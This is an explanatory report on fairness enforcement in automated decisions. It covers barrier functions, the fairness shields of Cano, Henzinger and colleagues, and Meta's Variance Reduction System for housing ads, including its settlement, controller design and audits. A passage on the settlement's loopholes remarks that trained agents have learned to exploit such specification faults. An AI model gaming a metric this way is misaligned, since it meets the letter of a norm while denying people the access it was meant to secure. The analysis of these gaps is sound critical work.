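where $s$ is the present state and $s'$ the next one. If $h(s)$ is not negative, then $(1-\alpha)h(s)$ is not negative either, so $s'$ is also a permitted state. The same argument applies to the step after that. After $k$ steps, $h$ is at least $(1-\alpha)^k h(s_0)$, which may approach zero but never falls below it.

Suppose a reactor must stay at or below 100 degrees, and let $h$ be 100 minus the temperature. At 90 degrees, $h$ is 10. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the next value of $h$ must be at least 8, so the temperature may rise to 92, then to 93.6, and so on in shrinking steps. With $\alpha = 1$, the temperature may rise to 100 in one step. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes $\alpha$ as controlling how aggressively a system may approach the boundary.

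The argument works only if every permitted state has an action that satisfies the condition. If the reactor can heat up by 3 degrees whatever the operator does, no action is safe at 99 degrees, and the designer must choose a smaller permitted set. *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* (2019) proves, for a more general form of the condition, that a system stays in a set exactly when a barrier function for that set exists.

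In reinforcement learning, a barrier function can serve as a filter on the learned policy's actions. This filter, called a shield, replaces any proposed action that would break the condition.

No published work appears to use a control barrier function to limit unfairness between groups. *The Social Responsibility Stack* (2025) comes closest, with a control-theoretic design for governing AI systems. In its medical triage example, the rate of missed cases may differ between groups by at most $\epsilon$. Its monitors escalate or roll the system back after a disparity exceeds the limit, whereas a barrier function would prevent the breach. *Blind Justice* (2018) trains a fair classifier with a different kind of barrier, a logarithmic penalty that grows steeply near the limit. As the constraint tightened, this penalty balanced the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, but training then broke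 down because the numbers became too large or too small for the computer.

### A limit on a running average

The closest case that researchers have worked out in detail is a stream of yes-or-no decisions. *Energy Shields for Fairness* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of two firms, A and B, that bid equally for advertising space on a website. A program chooses which firm's advertisement each visitor sees. Since the bids are equal, each firm should get about half the views, and A's share $\mu$ should stay between 0.4 and 0.6.

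Suppose A has had 40 of the first 100 views and the program picks B for the next visitor. A's share would fall to 40/101, or 0.396, so a shield overrides the choice and shows A's advertisement. This raises the share to 41/101, or 0.406. Cano and colleagues call this the naive shield. It overrides every decision that would take the average out of the interval, and no others.

The naive shield enforces the barrier condition with $\alpha = 1$. Let

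$$h = 0.1 - |\mu - 0.5|,$$

which is zero or more exactly when $\mu$ is between 0.4 and 0.6. With $\alpha = 1$ the condition becomes $h(s') \ge 0$, so the next average must be in the interval, and this is the test that the naive shield applies. The state has to include the number of views so far and A's share of them, which is another case of state augmentation. The rule also needs a few decisions before it can start. After three views A's share can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but from the fourth view onward the shield can always keep it in the interval.

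A smaller $\alpha$ makes the shield step in sooner. With $\alpha = 0.1$, it would override a choice of B when A has 44 of 100 views, because that choice would lower $h$ from 0.04 to 0.0356, and the condition requires at least 0.036. The margin above 0.4 at which the shield steps in shrinks as the run goes on, since one decision barely moves a long average. After 1,000 views, the same shield would step in only if A had 404 or fewer. So if the program keeps favouring B, A's share ends up near 0.4 whatever the value of $\alpha$.

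The naive shield can fail when there are two groups of applicants. Suppose acceptance rates may differ by at most 0.1, and a company has accepted 1 of 2 applicants from group A and 49 of 98 from group B. Both rates are 0.5, so the gap is zero. If the next applicant comes from A, A's rate becomes 1/3 or 2/3, and the gap is about 0.17 either way. Because a permitted state can lead to one where no decision is permitted, the margin below the limit is not a valid barrier function here, and the shield has to account for future applicants.

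### Planning the overrides in advance

*Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) applies a fairness limit at the end of each run of a fixed number of decisions. For each applicant, the shield receives the person's group, a classifier's recommendation and the cost of changing that recommendation, then makes the final decision. The limit is a hard constraint that must hold in every run, and the shield keeps the expected total cost as low as the limit allows.

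Dynamic programming finds the best shield by working backwards from the last decision. At the end, the remaining cost $v$ is zero if the gap is within the limit and infinite if it is not. Before that,

$$v(m) = \sum_x P(x)\,\min\{\,v(m_{\text{follow}}),\; c + v(m_{\text{override}})\,\},$$

where $m$ is the set of counts so far, $x$ is a possible next case with probability $P(x)$, and $c$ is the cost of an override in that case. The two values inside the brackets are the remaining costs after following and after overriding the recommendation.

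In the two-firm example, there are now four views to allocate, two for each firm. The program picks A with probability 0.7, and each override costs 1. A has had the first view, and the program picks A again. If the shield allows this, both remaining views must go to B, at an expected cost of 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If it overrides, each firm has one view. The third view can then follow the program, and only the last may need correcting, at an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. With the first override, the total is 1.58, which is more than 1.4, so the shield allows the program's choice. If overriding this choice cost only 0.5, the total would be 1.08, and the shield would override it.

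The calculation needs only the counts of past decisions, not their order. For demographic parity, the four counts are the number of people seen and the number accepted in each group. Computing a shield for 100 decisions took about a second. The designer also has to supply the probabilities of future cases, but errors in these raise the cost without affecting the fairness guarantee.

Such a shield always exists for demographic parity, because accepting everyone or refusing everyone leaves no gap between the groups' acceptance rates. Sometimes the guarantee forces the shield to do nearly that. Suppose the largest allowed gap is below 0.01 and the first 99 of 100 applicants come from group A. If the last comes from group B, B's acceptance rate will be either 0 or 100 per cent, so the shield must have accepted all 99 or refused all 99. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, which develops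 the same shields, Cano Córdoba (2025) acknowledges that planning for such improbable sequences can be too conservative.

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets about income, reoffending, credit and bank marketing, with fairness limits from 0.05 to 0.20. The shielded classifiers never broke a limit, while the unshielded ones broke the demographic parity limit in 44 per cent of runs and the equal opportunity limit in 65 per cent.

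The loss of accuracy differed greatly between the two norms. With a limit of 0.1, demographic parity reduced the classifiers' accuracy by less than 9 per cent on every dataset, and usually by less than 4. Equal opportunity reduced it by 8 to 20 per cent on the income and reoffending data and by more than half on the German credit data. In Cano Córdoba's results, it still reduced accuracy on the credit data by 25 to 38 per cent when the limit was raised to 0.2. One likely reason is that the shield receives information about whether a person qualified only after the decision, so it has to stay within the limit for every possible answer. The experiments supplied this information even for people who were refused, but a bank would not have it for applicants it turned down.

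### Fairness at the end of every period

A company that reports every quarter needs all its decisions so far to meet the fairness limit at the end of each quarter. The simplest approach, running the same shield again each quarter, doesn't guarantee this, because the combined decisions can violate the limit even when each quarter's decisions meet it. Similarly, a bank with equal approval rates for two groups at every step can have unequal pooled rates if the groups apply at different times.

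Cano and colleagues prove that reusing the shield is safe if both groups have equal numbers of applicants in every period. They also propose a stricter static shield, which keeps each group's acceptance rate within a fixed band in every period. A group's rate over several periods lies between its lowest and highest single-period rates, so it stays within the band too. However, with a band 0.1 wide, the guarantee needs at least ten applicants from each group in every period.

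A dynamic shield plans each new period using the counts from earlier periods, so it can correct an earlier imbalance. Its guarantee holds only if each group has enough people that one more decision cannot move a rate too far. If the condition for a fixed-band or dynamic shield can no longer hold, the shield stops intervening until the next period.

In tests with ten periods of 50 decisions, the shields met their conditions and the fairness limits this often:

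| Norm | Shield | Condition met | Limit met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Static, reused | 0% | 95.7% |
| | Static, fixed band | 43.8% | 83.1% |
| | Dynamic | 100% | 100% |
| Equal opportunity | Static, reused | 0% | 100% |
| | Static, fixed band | 4.1% | 56.4% |
| | Dynamic | 49.8% | 100% |

The reused shield performed well even though its guarantee never applied. The dynamic shield also reduced accuracy the least for demographic parity, by between 0.5 and 2.1 per cent with a limit of 0.1. The fixed band reduced it by 6 to 12 per cent. Cano and colleagues still recommend static shields for very fast decisions, such as delivering online advertisements, because a dynamic shield has to stop and recalculate.

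All these shields assume that past decisions do not change who applies later or how qualified those applicants are. They therefore leave out how lending decisions affect borrowers' records, which the lending simulations were built to study.

### Random overrides

In the study of software, a safety property means that nothing bad ever happens. The requirement that the average never cross a limit is a safety property, and any violation shows up at a definite moment. A liveness property means that something good eventually happens, for example that A's share of views converges to one half. No finite record can refute it, because the share could still converge later. The naive shield provides safety but not liveness, because A's share can stay at 0.4 forever if the program favours B.

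The energy shields in the 2026 paper are designed to achieve both. The designer chooses a pivot and an energy function $\zeta(\mu)$, which is zero at the pivot and rises on either side. When A's share $\mu$ is above the pivot, the shield replaces each of A's advertisements with one of B's with probability $\zeta(\mu)$, and leaves B's alone. When the share is below the pivot, it replaces B's with A's in the same way. The shield therefore intervenes more often as the share moves away from the pivot.

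Placing the pivot at the desired share does not work if the program is biased. Suppose it picks A with probability $p = 0.7$, the pivot is 0.5 and the energy is $4(\mu-0.5)^2$. When A's share is 0.7, the shield replaces 16 per cent of A's advertisements, so A's chance of the next view is 0.7 × 0.84 = 0.588 and its share falls. But the overrides then become rarer. The share stops falling when it equals A's chance of the next view:

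$$\mu = 0.7\,\big(1 - 4(\mu-0.5)^2\big).$$

The solution is 9/14, or about 0.64, which is outside the tolerated interval. The average cannot settle at 0.5 because the shield does not intervene there, and without intervention the program's decisions raise A's share again.

Cano and colleagues prove that, when $p$ is above the desired share $\mu^*$, the average converges to $\mu^*$ with probability 1 exactly when

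$$\zeta(\mu^*) = \frac{p-\mu^*}{p}.$$

For the share to settle at 0.5, the shield must replace 0.2/0.7, or about 29 per cent, of A's advertisements at that point. The pivot therefore has to lie below the target, and the synthesis procedure places it there automatically. If the average may range from 0.4 to 0.6 in the short run and must end between 0.49 and 0.51, the pivot goes at 0.445, midway between the two lower limits. The procedure then searches a family of energy functions, all with the required value at their intended resting point, for the least steep one that keeps the risk of a short-run violation below a chosen level. Steeper functions lead to fewer violations but make the shield intervene more strongly.

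A shield that settles at 0.5 changes 20 per cent of all decisions in the long run. No shield could settle there with fewer changes, because each override moves only one view from A to B.

The short-run guarantee is much weaker. Under the theorem, if the average settles at 0.5, the probability that it is outside the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 after $t$ decisions is at most $2e^{-t/3200}$. This bound exceeds 1, and so is uninformative, for roughly the first 2,200 decisions, and it falls to 5 per cent after about 11,800. As stated, the theorem also requires $p$ itself to lie in the tolerated interval, which excludes a program as biased as the one in the example. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and their procedure calculates the risk directly for the early decisions and uses the bound only for later ones.

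The guarantee also starts only after a burn-in period, and choosing the length of that period is partly a moral decision. Cano and colleagues suggest that a college might wait two years before judging a shield's effect on admissions, and the guarantee would not cover applicants during those two years.

If $p$ is unknown, the shield can estimate it from past decisions, and the average still converges to the target. If $p$ keeps changing, convergence is no longer guaranteed, but the average still ends up in some interval. With the energy function $4(\mu-0.5)^2$, that interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75 however the program behaves.

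### Comparison with earlier shields

In a simulated stream with $p = 0.3$, the naive shield and an earlier periodic shield kept the average between 0.4 and 0.6 but left it close to the edge of that range. When Cano and colleagues gave these two shields a narrower target of 0.49 to 0.51, the shields met it only by intervening much more. The energy shield intervened less than they did at the narrower target and still moved the average towards 0.5. Some of this advantage should fade with time, because in the long run holding the average at 0.49 requires overriding 19 per cent of decisions, and holding it at 0.5 requires overriding 20 per cent.

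They also compared shields for demographic parity on the income, reoffending and credit data. These are averages over 18 combinations of data, protected group and classifier, with 500 decisions in each run:

| Shield | Gap after a third of the run | Final gap | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.043 | 0.026 | 24.7 |
| Static, reused | 0.045 | 0.036 | 23.5 |
| Dynamic | 0.072 | 0.072 | 5.9 |

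The energy shield had the smallest final gap, but its long-run target was a gap of at most 0.075, while the older shields only had to stay within 0.15. The dynamic shield met that looser bound with about a quarter of the overrides. If the norm requires only 0.15, the dynamic shield is the better choice. The energy shield makes sense if a gap of 0.15 is tolerable only for a while. Even then, its guarantee holds only in the limit, not after 500 decisions, and in one of the 18 combinations its average final gap was still 0.095.

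### The person whose decision changes

A fairness shield corrects an imbalance in past decisions by changing the outcome for whoever comes next. Two job applicants with identical files can get different answers because one applied after a run of acceptances and the other after a run of refusals. The rejected applicant can object that they were turned down because of decisions about other people.

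This objection is weak in the advertising example, because the shield takes a view from firm A only when A has already had more than its share. The same is true of a child who misses a doughnut after having had an extra one. The objection is stronger in hiring or lending, where most people apply once, so an applicant who is turned down to correct an imbalance usually did not benefit from the earlier decisions.

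The shields for two groups take acceptances from one group as well as giving them to the other. Suppose a classifier accepts 40 per cent of group A and 70 per cent of group B, and an energy shield closes the gap. In the long run, the shield changes 23 per cent of A's refusals into acceptances and 23 per cent of B's acceptances into refusals, so both rates settle at 54 per cent. Out of 100 people in each group, 14 in A gain an acceptance and 16 in B lose one. A designer who thought it wrong to take acceptances away would have to forbid those overrides separately.

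Work on physical safety leaves the same choice open. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) uses a barrier condition to keep vehicles apart, and proves that it works however two vehicles divide the necessary correction. Safety therefore does not determine which driver has to give way. *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) studies that division directly, using barrier functions to define each agent's responsibility.

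One reply to the applicant is that the shield can be made to change mainly borderline decisions. In *Fairness Shields*, the classifier can assign a high cost to changing a clear decision and a low cost to changing a borderline one. But the shield receives only each applicant's group, the recommendation and this cost. In the experiments every override cost the same, so the shields could not distinguish borderline cases from clear ones. Cano and colleagues leave costs based on the classifier's confidence to future work.

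Random overrides also partly address this objection. Under the naive shield, an applicant who arrives when the average is at its limit is sure to have the recommendation overridden, while someone who arrives a little earlier faces no override. With an energy shield, once the average has settled, everyone with the same group and recommendation has nearly the same chance of an override. This spreads the risk more fairly but still ignores how strong each person's case is.

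Cano Córdoba suggests using the shield to filter the recommendations a human expert receives. The expert could then look at the whole file and restore a decision that the shield had changed for reasons unrelated to the applicant. But the shield could no longer guarantee the limit on the gap, because the expert would make the final decisions.

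## Housing advertisements at Meta: from a legal settlement to a learned controller

Cano and colleagues tested their shields on stored data and simulated streams. In January 2023 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, began correcting live decisions about which Americans see housing advertisements. Its Variance Reduction System (VRS) works somewhat like a shield, because it alters individual decisions to pull a running share back towards a target. The target came from a lawsuit, so the case shows how a norm gets from a statute into a trained controller.

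### From the Fair Housing Act to a settlement

The Fair Housing Act forbids discrimination in housing because of race, colour, religion, sex, disability, familial status or national origin. In June 2022 the US Department of Justice sued Meta under the Act. According to the department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement with Meta Platforms*, the lawsuit challenged three uses of these traits: advertisers could choose their audiences by them, a "lookalike" tool used them to find people similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and Meta's delivery algorithms used them to decide who in the chosen audience saw an advertisement. The department alleged both disparate treatment, because Meta intentionally classified people, and disparate impact, because the system affected groups differently.

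The two sides filed a settlement on the same day. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing but accepted a penalty of $115,054, the largest the Act allowed. It also agreed to withdraw the lookalike tool for housing and to build the VRS. The parties had until December 2022 to agree on how far the system had to reduce disparities. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and the department could return to court.

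By this stage the norm was much narrower than the Act, because the system has to correct delivery only by sex and estimated race or ethnicity. In *Expanding Our Work on Ads Fairness* (2022), Meta also promised to match the audience's age, but the final targets leave out age, which is not a protected trait under the Act.

### Variance and coverage

The settlement compares two sets of shares. An impression is one display of an advertisement, and a group's delivered share $d_g$ is its share of the advertisement's impressions. Its eligible share $e_g$ describes the audience that the advertiser chose. The variance, which is not the variance of statistics, is half the summed gap between them:

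$$V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_g |e_g - d_g|.$$

Here is an invented advertisement for a flat:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 20% | 32% | 12 points |
| Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
| White | 50% | 38% | 12 points |
| Other | 10% | 8% | 2 points |

The gaps add up to 28 points, and the variance is half of that, 14 per cent, because each misplaced impression counts twice, as a surplus in one group and a shortfall in another. To match the eligible shares, Meta would have to move 14 of every 100 impressions to someone in another group.

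The eligible share counts people who fit the advertiser's criteria and saw any advertisement on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, weighting each person by how many they saw. If an audience has 100 men who each saw 300 advertisements and 100 women who each saw 200, the men's eligible share is 60 per cent. The weighting is practical because Meta can show an advertisement for a flat only to people who are using its apps, but it makes the target depend on Meta's past delivery. Ebadolahi (2025) argues in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for lawyers and regulators, that a goal of this kind should not depend on earlier delivery outcomes.

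Meta's paper on the system, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), offers two readings of the norm. If the advertiser's criteria are regarded as picking out the people who qualify for the advertisement, equal treatment within that audience is equal opportunity. If they are regarded as only a rough guess at who might be interested, it is demographic parity.

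The parties did not require a low variance for every advertisement. They set targets for coverage, the percentage of housing advertisements whose variance stays within a limit. In a letter to the court, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) gave targets that rose in three stages during 2023. The table shows the first and last stages for advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions, beside the results that Meta reported:

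| Trait and limit | Target, April 2023 | Result | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, variance ≤ 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, variance ≤ 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, variance ≤ 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, variance ≤ 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

A coverage target resembles a chance constraint because it limits how often breaches may occur. It does not limit how large the permitted breaches can be, so an advertisement with a variance of 11 per cent counts the same as one with 60 per cent.

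The consulting firm Guidehouse, which Meta proposed and pays with the department's consent, checks the results. For its *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Guidehouse recalculated coverage from totals that Meta supplied for each advertisement and got exactly Meta's figures. It also ran Meta's measurement process on artificial data. If Meta misses a target once, it only has to explain the failure and say how it will correct it. The parties may start the formal process for disputes over compliance reports only after two missed periods in a row.

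### How the controller adjusts bids

Whenever a user reaches a space for an advertisement, the candidates compete for it in an auction. Each has a score,

$$\text{score} = m \times \text{advertiser's bid} + \text{quality bid},$$

where the quality bid reflects the user's experience and $m$ is a multiplier that the VRS controls. Suppose a housing advertisement has an advertiser's bid of 2 and a quality bid of 1, and the strongest rival scores 4. With $m = 1$ the housing advertisement scores 3 and loses. It needs a multiplier above 1.5 to win.

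Timmaraju and colleagues model the choice of multiplier as an MDP. The state has two parts. One is an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises a user's behaviour on the platform. It comes from a model that predicts clicks, and Meta excludes inputs that contain protected traits or derive directly from them. The other records only whether each group has so far received more or less than its eligible share of the advertisement, so a group that is 1 point short looks the same as one that is 30 points short.

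The controller can raise the bid or leave it unchanged. A second version either raises or lowers it. Both change the bid by multiplying it by a fixed number taken from past auctions. The higher multiplier would have moved a housing advertisement to the top about 40 per cent of the time, and the lower one would have moved it to the bottom about 85 per cent of the time.

The reward counts impressions over a batch. If $n_g$ is the number that went to group $g$ and $v_g$ is the group's delivered share minus its eligible share when the batch began, then

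$$R = -\sum_g \operatorname{sign}(v_g)\, n_g.$$

Each impression adds 1 to the reward if it goes to a group that is behind and subtracts 1 if it goes to a group that is ahead. If women are behind and a batch of ten impressions goes to seven women and three men, the reward is 7 − 3 = 4.

To protect privacy, the controller receives only the total reward for the batch, not the gender of each of the ten people, so it has to estimate how much each impression contributed. A neural network predicts a value for each impression from the user's embedding and the state of the advertisement, and training adjusts the predictions until their sum is close to the total. Over many batches, the network learns which kinds of behaviour go with higher totals. When the advertisement has reached too few women, a user whose behaviour suggests an 80 per cent chance of being a woman is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average,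 so the controller raises the bid. A user with a 30 per cent chance is worth −0.4, so it does not. Although Meta keeps gender and race out of the inputs, the controller can succeed only by learning to estimate them indirectly.

Meta also adds random noise to each group's count before it calculates the reward or the variance. This technique, differential privacy, limits what anyone can infer about one person from a total. Each batch gets its own noise, so the error grows with the number of batches, but more slowly than the count does. If a batch has 100 impressions and noise with a standard deviation of 5, the typical error is 5 per cent after one batch. After 100 batches it is 50 in 10,000, or 0.5 per cent. The system therefore has the least reliable information about advertisements with the fewest impressions.

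Race adds another source of error because Meta does not ask users for it, but estimates the probability of each race from a person's surname and postal code. For the compliance figures, Meta assigns a person a race when its probability reaches 50 per cent. Guidehouse found that variance and coverage are sensitive to this threshold, but accepted it as standard practice.

Gender and race each have their own controller. Each controller has one vote, and a tie means no adjustment, so with two controllers the system raises a bid only if both vote to raise it. Suppose an advertisement has reached too few women and too few Black users. The system raises the bid for a user whose behaviour resembles that of Black women, but not for one whose behaviour resembles that of White women or Black men.

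In the version that can lower bids, a reduction replaces "no adjustment". If Meta makes this substitution after the vote, as the paper's description suggests, every disagreement between the controllers lowers the bid, although Timmaraju and colleagues describe the tie rule as conservative. With two evenly divided and unrelated traits, the system would then raise bids for about a quarter of users and lower them for the rest.

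Separate controllers also leave combinations of traits unprotected. If half of an ad's impressions go to Black women and half to White men, both gender and race are evenly balanced, even though Black men and White women never see the ad.

### A reward in place of a constraint

In the lending simulations, the bank maximised profit within limits set by the norm. Meta's controller pursues only the norm. Its reward does not include what the advertiser pays, how many people see the advertisement, the 10 per cent limit or the coverage target. A CMDP could have expressed a limit on each group's share, since this is a ratio with a fixed target. Meta instead trained the controller to push every advertisement towards its eligible shares, and the size of the multipliers determines how hard it pushes. If coverage fell short, a Lagrangian multiplier would adjust automatically, but Meta's learning algorithm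 would not, so engineers would have to change the system.

Timmaraju and colleagues observe that the controller's actions do not influence later states, because a user's embedding depends on what the user does on the platform, and the record of which groups are behind changes only at the end of a batch. They conclude that the best policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and that standard algorithms such as Q-learning are more complex than the task requires. The problem is close to a contextual bandit, in which an action affects only the immediate reward.

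The observation holds only within a batch. Between batches, the controller's actions change which groups are behind, as intended. Ignoring this probably does little harm, because an impression for a group that is behind usually helps both now and later. But a controller that optimizes only for immediate effects cannot learn to save part of the day's budget for later, which might help if women in some audience mostly used the app in the evening. It also does not account for what an advertisement does for the person who sees it.

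### Simulated and live results

Meta trained the controller on data from a simulator that replays logged auctions, and then tested it for two weeks on the live system. Timmaraju and colleagues report how far it reduced the share of housing advertisements with a variance above 10 per cent:

| Version | Gender, simulated | Gender, live | Race, simulated | Race, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raises bids only | 84% | 54% | 51% | 30% |
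| Raises and lowers bids | 92% | 76% | 68% | 54% |

The paper attributes the weaker live results to the overhead of serving real users and to a simulator that does not fully reproduce live auctions. It reports how much the share of advertisements over the limit fell, but not the share itself. If 40 per cent of advertisements had been over the limit for race, a reduction of 54 per cent would leave about 18 per cent over it, just meeting the final target of 81 per cent coverage.

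Lowering bids helped in every comparison. It is also easier than raising them, because the lower multiplier has its intended effect about twice as often as the higher one. A system that is more reliable at holding back one group's impressions than at winning them for another can reduce variance without much helping the group that was behind.

### The external audit

Neither Meta's tests nor Guidehouse's reports show how the system affects what advertisers pay or how many people see their advertisements. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, measured both by buying advertisements as ordinary customers. They ran each advertisement twice, once declared as housing, which switches the VRS on, and once undeclared. Meta forbids undeclared housing advertisements, so they used six others: two for universities and one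 each for a hair product, golf, insurance and a financial product. The hair product was likely to attract mostly Black women and golf mostly White men, so any correction by the VRS would be easy to see.

Each advertisement had a budget of $20 and ran for 24 hours. The audiences came from North Carolina's voter records, which list gender and race. Each audience contained equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women. Meta does not tell advertisers the race of the people they reach, but it reports their media market. The researchers therefore took only Black voters from some markets and only White voters from the rest, so that they could infer race from location. Six advertisements, two traits and three audiences gave 36 pairs.

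The VRS met the settlement's requirements. In all 18 pairs that tested race, the variance was above 10 per cent without the system and below 10 per cent with it, and in 15 of them the system brought it below 5 per cent. The pairs that tested gender are less informative, because in 15 of 18 the variance was under 5 per cent even without the system.

These figures rest on an estimate, since only Meta knows the true eligible shares. Imana and colleagues used the average delivery of the advertisements with the VRS switched on, which was 42 per cent Black and 58 per cent White. This is partly circular, because it assumes that the system hits its target on average. But the estimate is probably close, because the listed voters whom Meta had matched to real accounts were 43 per cent Black and 57 per cent White.

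With the VRS on, advertisements reached 9.8 per cent fewer people on average, and the cost per person reached rose by 12.0 per cent. These are largely the same finding, because the budget was fixed at $20, and reaching about a tenth fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 11 per cent. Some increase is to be expected, because an unrestricted algorithm can choose the cheapest impressions.

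For the hair product, Imana and colleagues also counted the people reached in each group. In four of six comparisons, one by race and three by gender, both groups lost exposure when the VRS was on. In a fifth, one racial group lost heavily and the other did not gain to match. (They later corrected an error in the figures for men, and say that it does not affect their conclusions.)

The design leaves some uncertainty. The researchers had to run the two versions of each advertisement on different people to keep them from bidding against each other, so the versions may have faced different competition. They repeated each pair on three audiences to reduce this problem. They also had to infer from public statements that declaring an advertisement as housing switches the VRS on, and any other effect of the declaration would appear in the results as an effect of the VRS. Finally, the system took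 a few hours to start working, a large part of a one-day campaign, so the average loss of reach could differ for campaigns that run for weeks.

Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) that it would extend the VRS to advertisements for jobs and credit, which the settlement does not cover. Imana and colleagues tested this by declaring the hair product advertisement under each category. The audience was 43 to 44 per cent Black when the advertisement was declared as housing, and 55 to 60 per cent Black when it was declared as employment or credit. The latter range is close to the 60 to 65 per cent recorded without any declaration, and the variance for those two categories stayed above 10 per cent. The test covers only one advertisement and three audiences, but it suggests that the same method has a much weaker effect where no court-supervised target applies. Meta has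 since replaced the credit category with a broader one for financial products and services (*2025 Out-of-cycle changes*, 2025), so the result for credit describes the older arrangement.

### What the terms permit

Imana and colleagues also found three ways Meta could meet the targets without giving more people access to housing advertisements. These are faults in the terms that people negotiated, and they would exist even if the controller never learned to exploit them. Trained agents in other experiments have learned to exploit such faults.

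The variance counts every impression, including repeat views by the same person. An advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero for gender if men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience. The audit did not find repetition on that scale, but it did find that fewer people saw the advertisements overall, a change that does not show up in the compliance figures. Imana and colleagues recommend calculating variance from reach, the number of different people who see an advertisement.

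Coverage counts every advertisement equally, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, and Meta can choose which advertisements are allowed to miss the limit. To estimate how much this could matter, Imana and colleagues used 32,867 political advertisements from 2024, with 1.3 billion impressions. The target of 81 per cent for race allows 19 per cent of advertisements to miss the limit. These would contain about 19 per cent of all impressions if they were chosen at random, but 79 per cent if they were the largest. Under the stricter limit of 5 per cent variance, exempting the largest advertisements would exempt 90 per cent of impressions. The calculation assumes that housing advertisements vary in size as political ones do.

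There is no evidence that Meta has made this choice. Guidehouse's figures are slight evidence against it, since coverage for gender was 95.1 per cent among advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions and 93.7 per cent among those with at least 300. Privacy noise also affects larger advertisements less, which should make them easier to correct. But Guidehouse's two categories do not separate an advertisement with 2,000 impressions from one with two million. Imana and colleagues suggest separate targets for advertisements of different sizes. Guidehouse already receives the number of impressions for each advertisement, so it could check whether those that miss the limit are unusually large.

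The terms also permit levelling down, in which the better-off group loses and the other gains nothing. Suppose the eligible shares are equal and an advertisement would normally get 600 impressions among women and 400 among men. Meta can bring the variance to zero in several ways:

| Result | Women | Men | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 600 | 400 | 10% |
| Impressions moved from women to men | 500 | 500 | 0% |
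| Impressions taken from women only | 400 | 400 | 0% |
| Both groups lose | 350 | 350 | 0% |

The last three results score equally well on the variance because it depends only on shares. In four comparisons, the audit found that both groups lost exposure, which the terms allow. This is a small sample from one advertisement, but the average loss of reach across all 36 pairs suggests that it was not an anomaly.

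Ebadolahi argues that no demographic group benefits from levelling down. This is clearest for something like a vaccine, where one person's loss does nothing for anyone else. It is less clear for housing, because people compete for it. If fewer women hear about a flat, each man who applies has a somewhat better chance of getting it, even if no more men see the advertisement. Competition gives little reason to show the advertisement to fewer people in both groups, since those who no longer see it lose their chance altogether. It also doesn't arise when a lender or insurer can serve everyone who applies.

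Imana and colleagues propose ruling the problem out by adding another constraint to the VRS, which would keep the total number of impressions from falling. They cite simulations in which fairness rules for advertising tended to level down without such a constraint. Meta would have to estimate how many impressions each advertisement would have had without the correction, which no one can observe for an advertisement that runs only once. Meta could get an estimate by leaving the VRS off for a random sample, but those advertisements would go uncorrected during that time. Meta could also change how the auction sets prices, so that the company bears part of the cost.

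### Splitting the budget

To find out whether the higher cost was unavoidable, Imana and colleagues tried a much simpler method, dividing the $20 into four $5 campaigns for White men, White women, Black men and Black women. They compared the combined result with a single $20 campaign under the VRS, using the same six advertisements, two traits and three audiences. In the great majority of the 36 comparisons, the split campaigns reached more people in each group, at a lower cost per person.

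The result shows that the same money can buy more exposure for everyone than the VRS provides. The comparison is only with the VRS, so it does not establish whether correction adds cost relative to ordinary delivery. Imana and colleagues acknowledge that equal spending does not guarantee equal impressions, because some groups cost more to reach than others. The main attraction of equal spending is that an advertiser can see and check the rule, whereas Meta does not disclose how the VRS changes bids or costs.

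Most advertisers do not know the race of their audience, and Meta bars housing advertisers from selecting people by protected traits. Imana and colleagues suggest that Meta divide the budget on the advertiser's behalf, using the same estimates of race as the VRS. Meta would then have to place each user in a group before showing an advertisement, whereas the VRS was designed to set bids without using anyone's recorded gender or estimated race. The Department of Justice had based its claim of disparate treatment partly on Meta's intentional classification of users, so a system that sorted them by race to help them might need the department's approval. Dividing the budget by two genders and four racial categories would also turn one campaign into at least eight, and a small budget might be too small to split among them.

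Meta does not appear to have replied publicly to the audit. Even if it did, some disagreements would be hard to settle, because Meta could attribute a discrepancy to the noise added for privacy. Imana and colleagues complain that Meta did not disclose the batch size or the strength of the privacy guarantee, either in its public documents or to the reviewer. However, Guidehouse's report notes that a January 2023 agreement defines the privacy parameters, so the reviewer may have known more than outsiders did.

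### After June 2026

The settlement bound Meta for four years, and court oversight was due to end on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the Department of Justice appears to have announced an extension, a replacement or a decision to switch off the VRS, though they could have filed something in court without announcing it.

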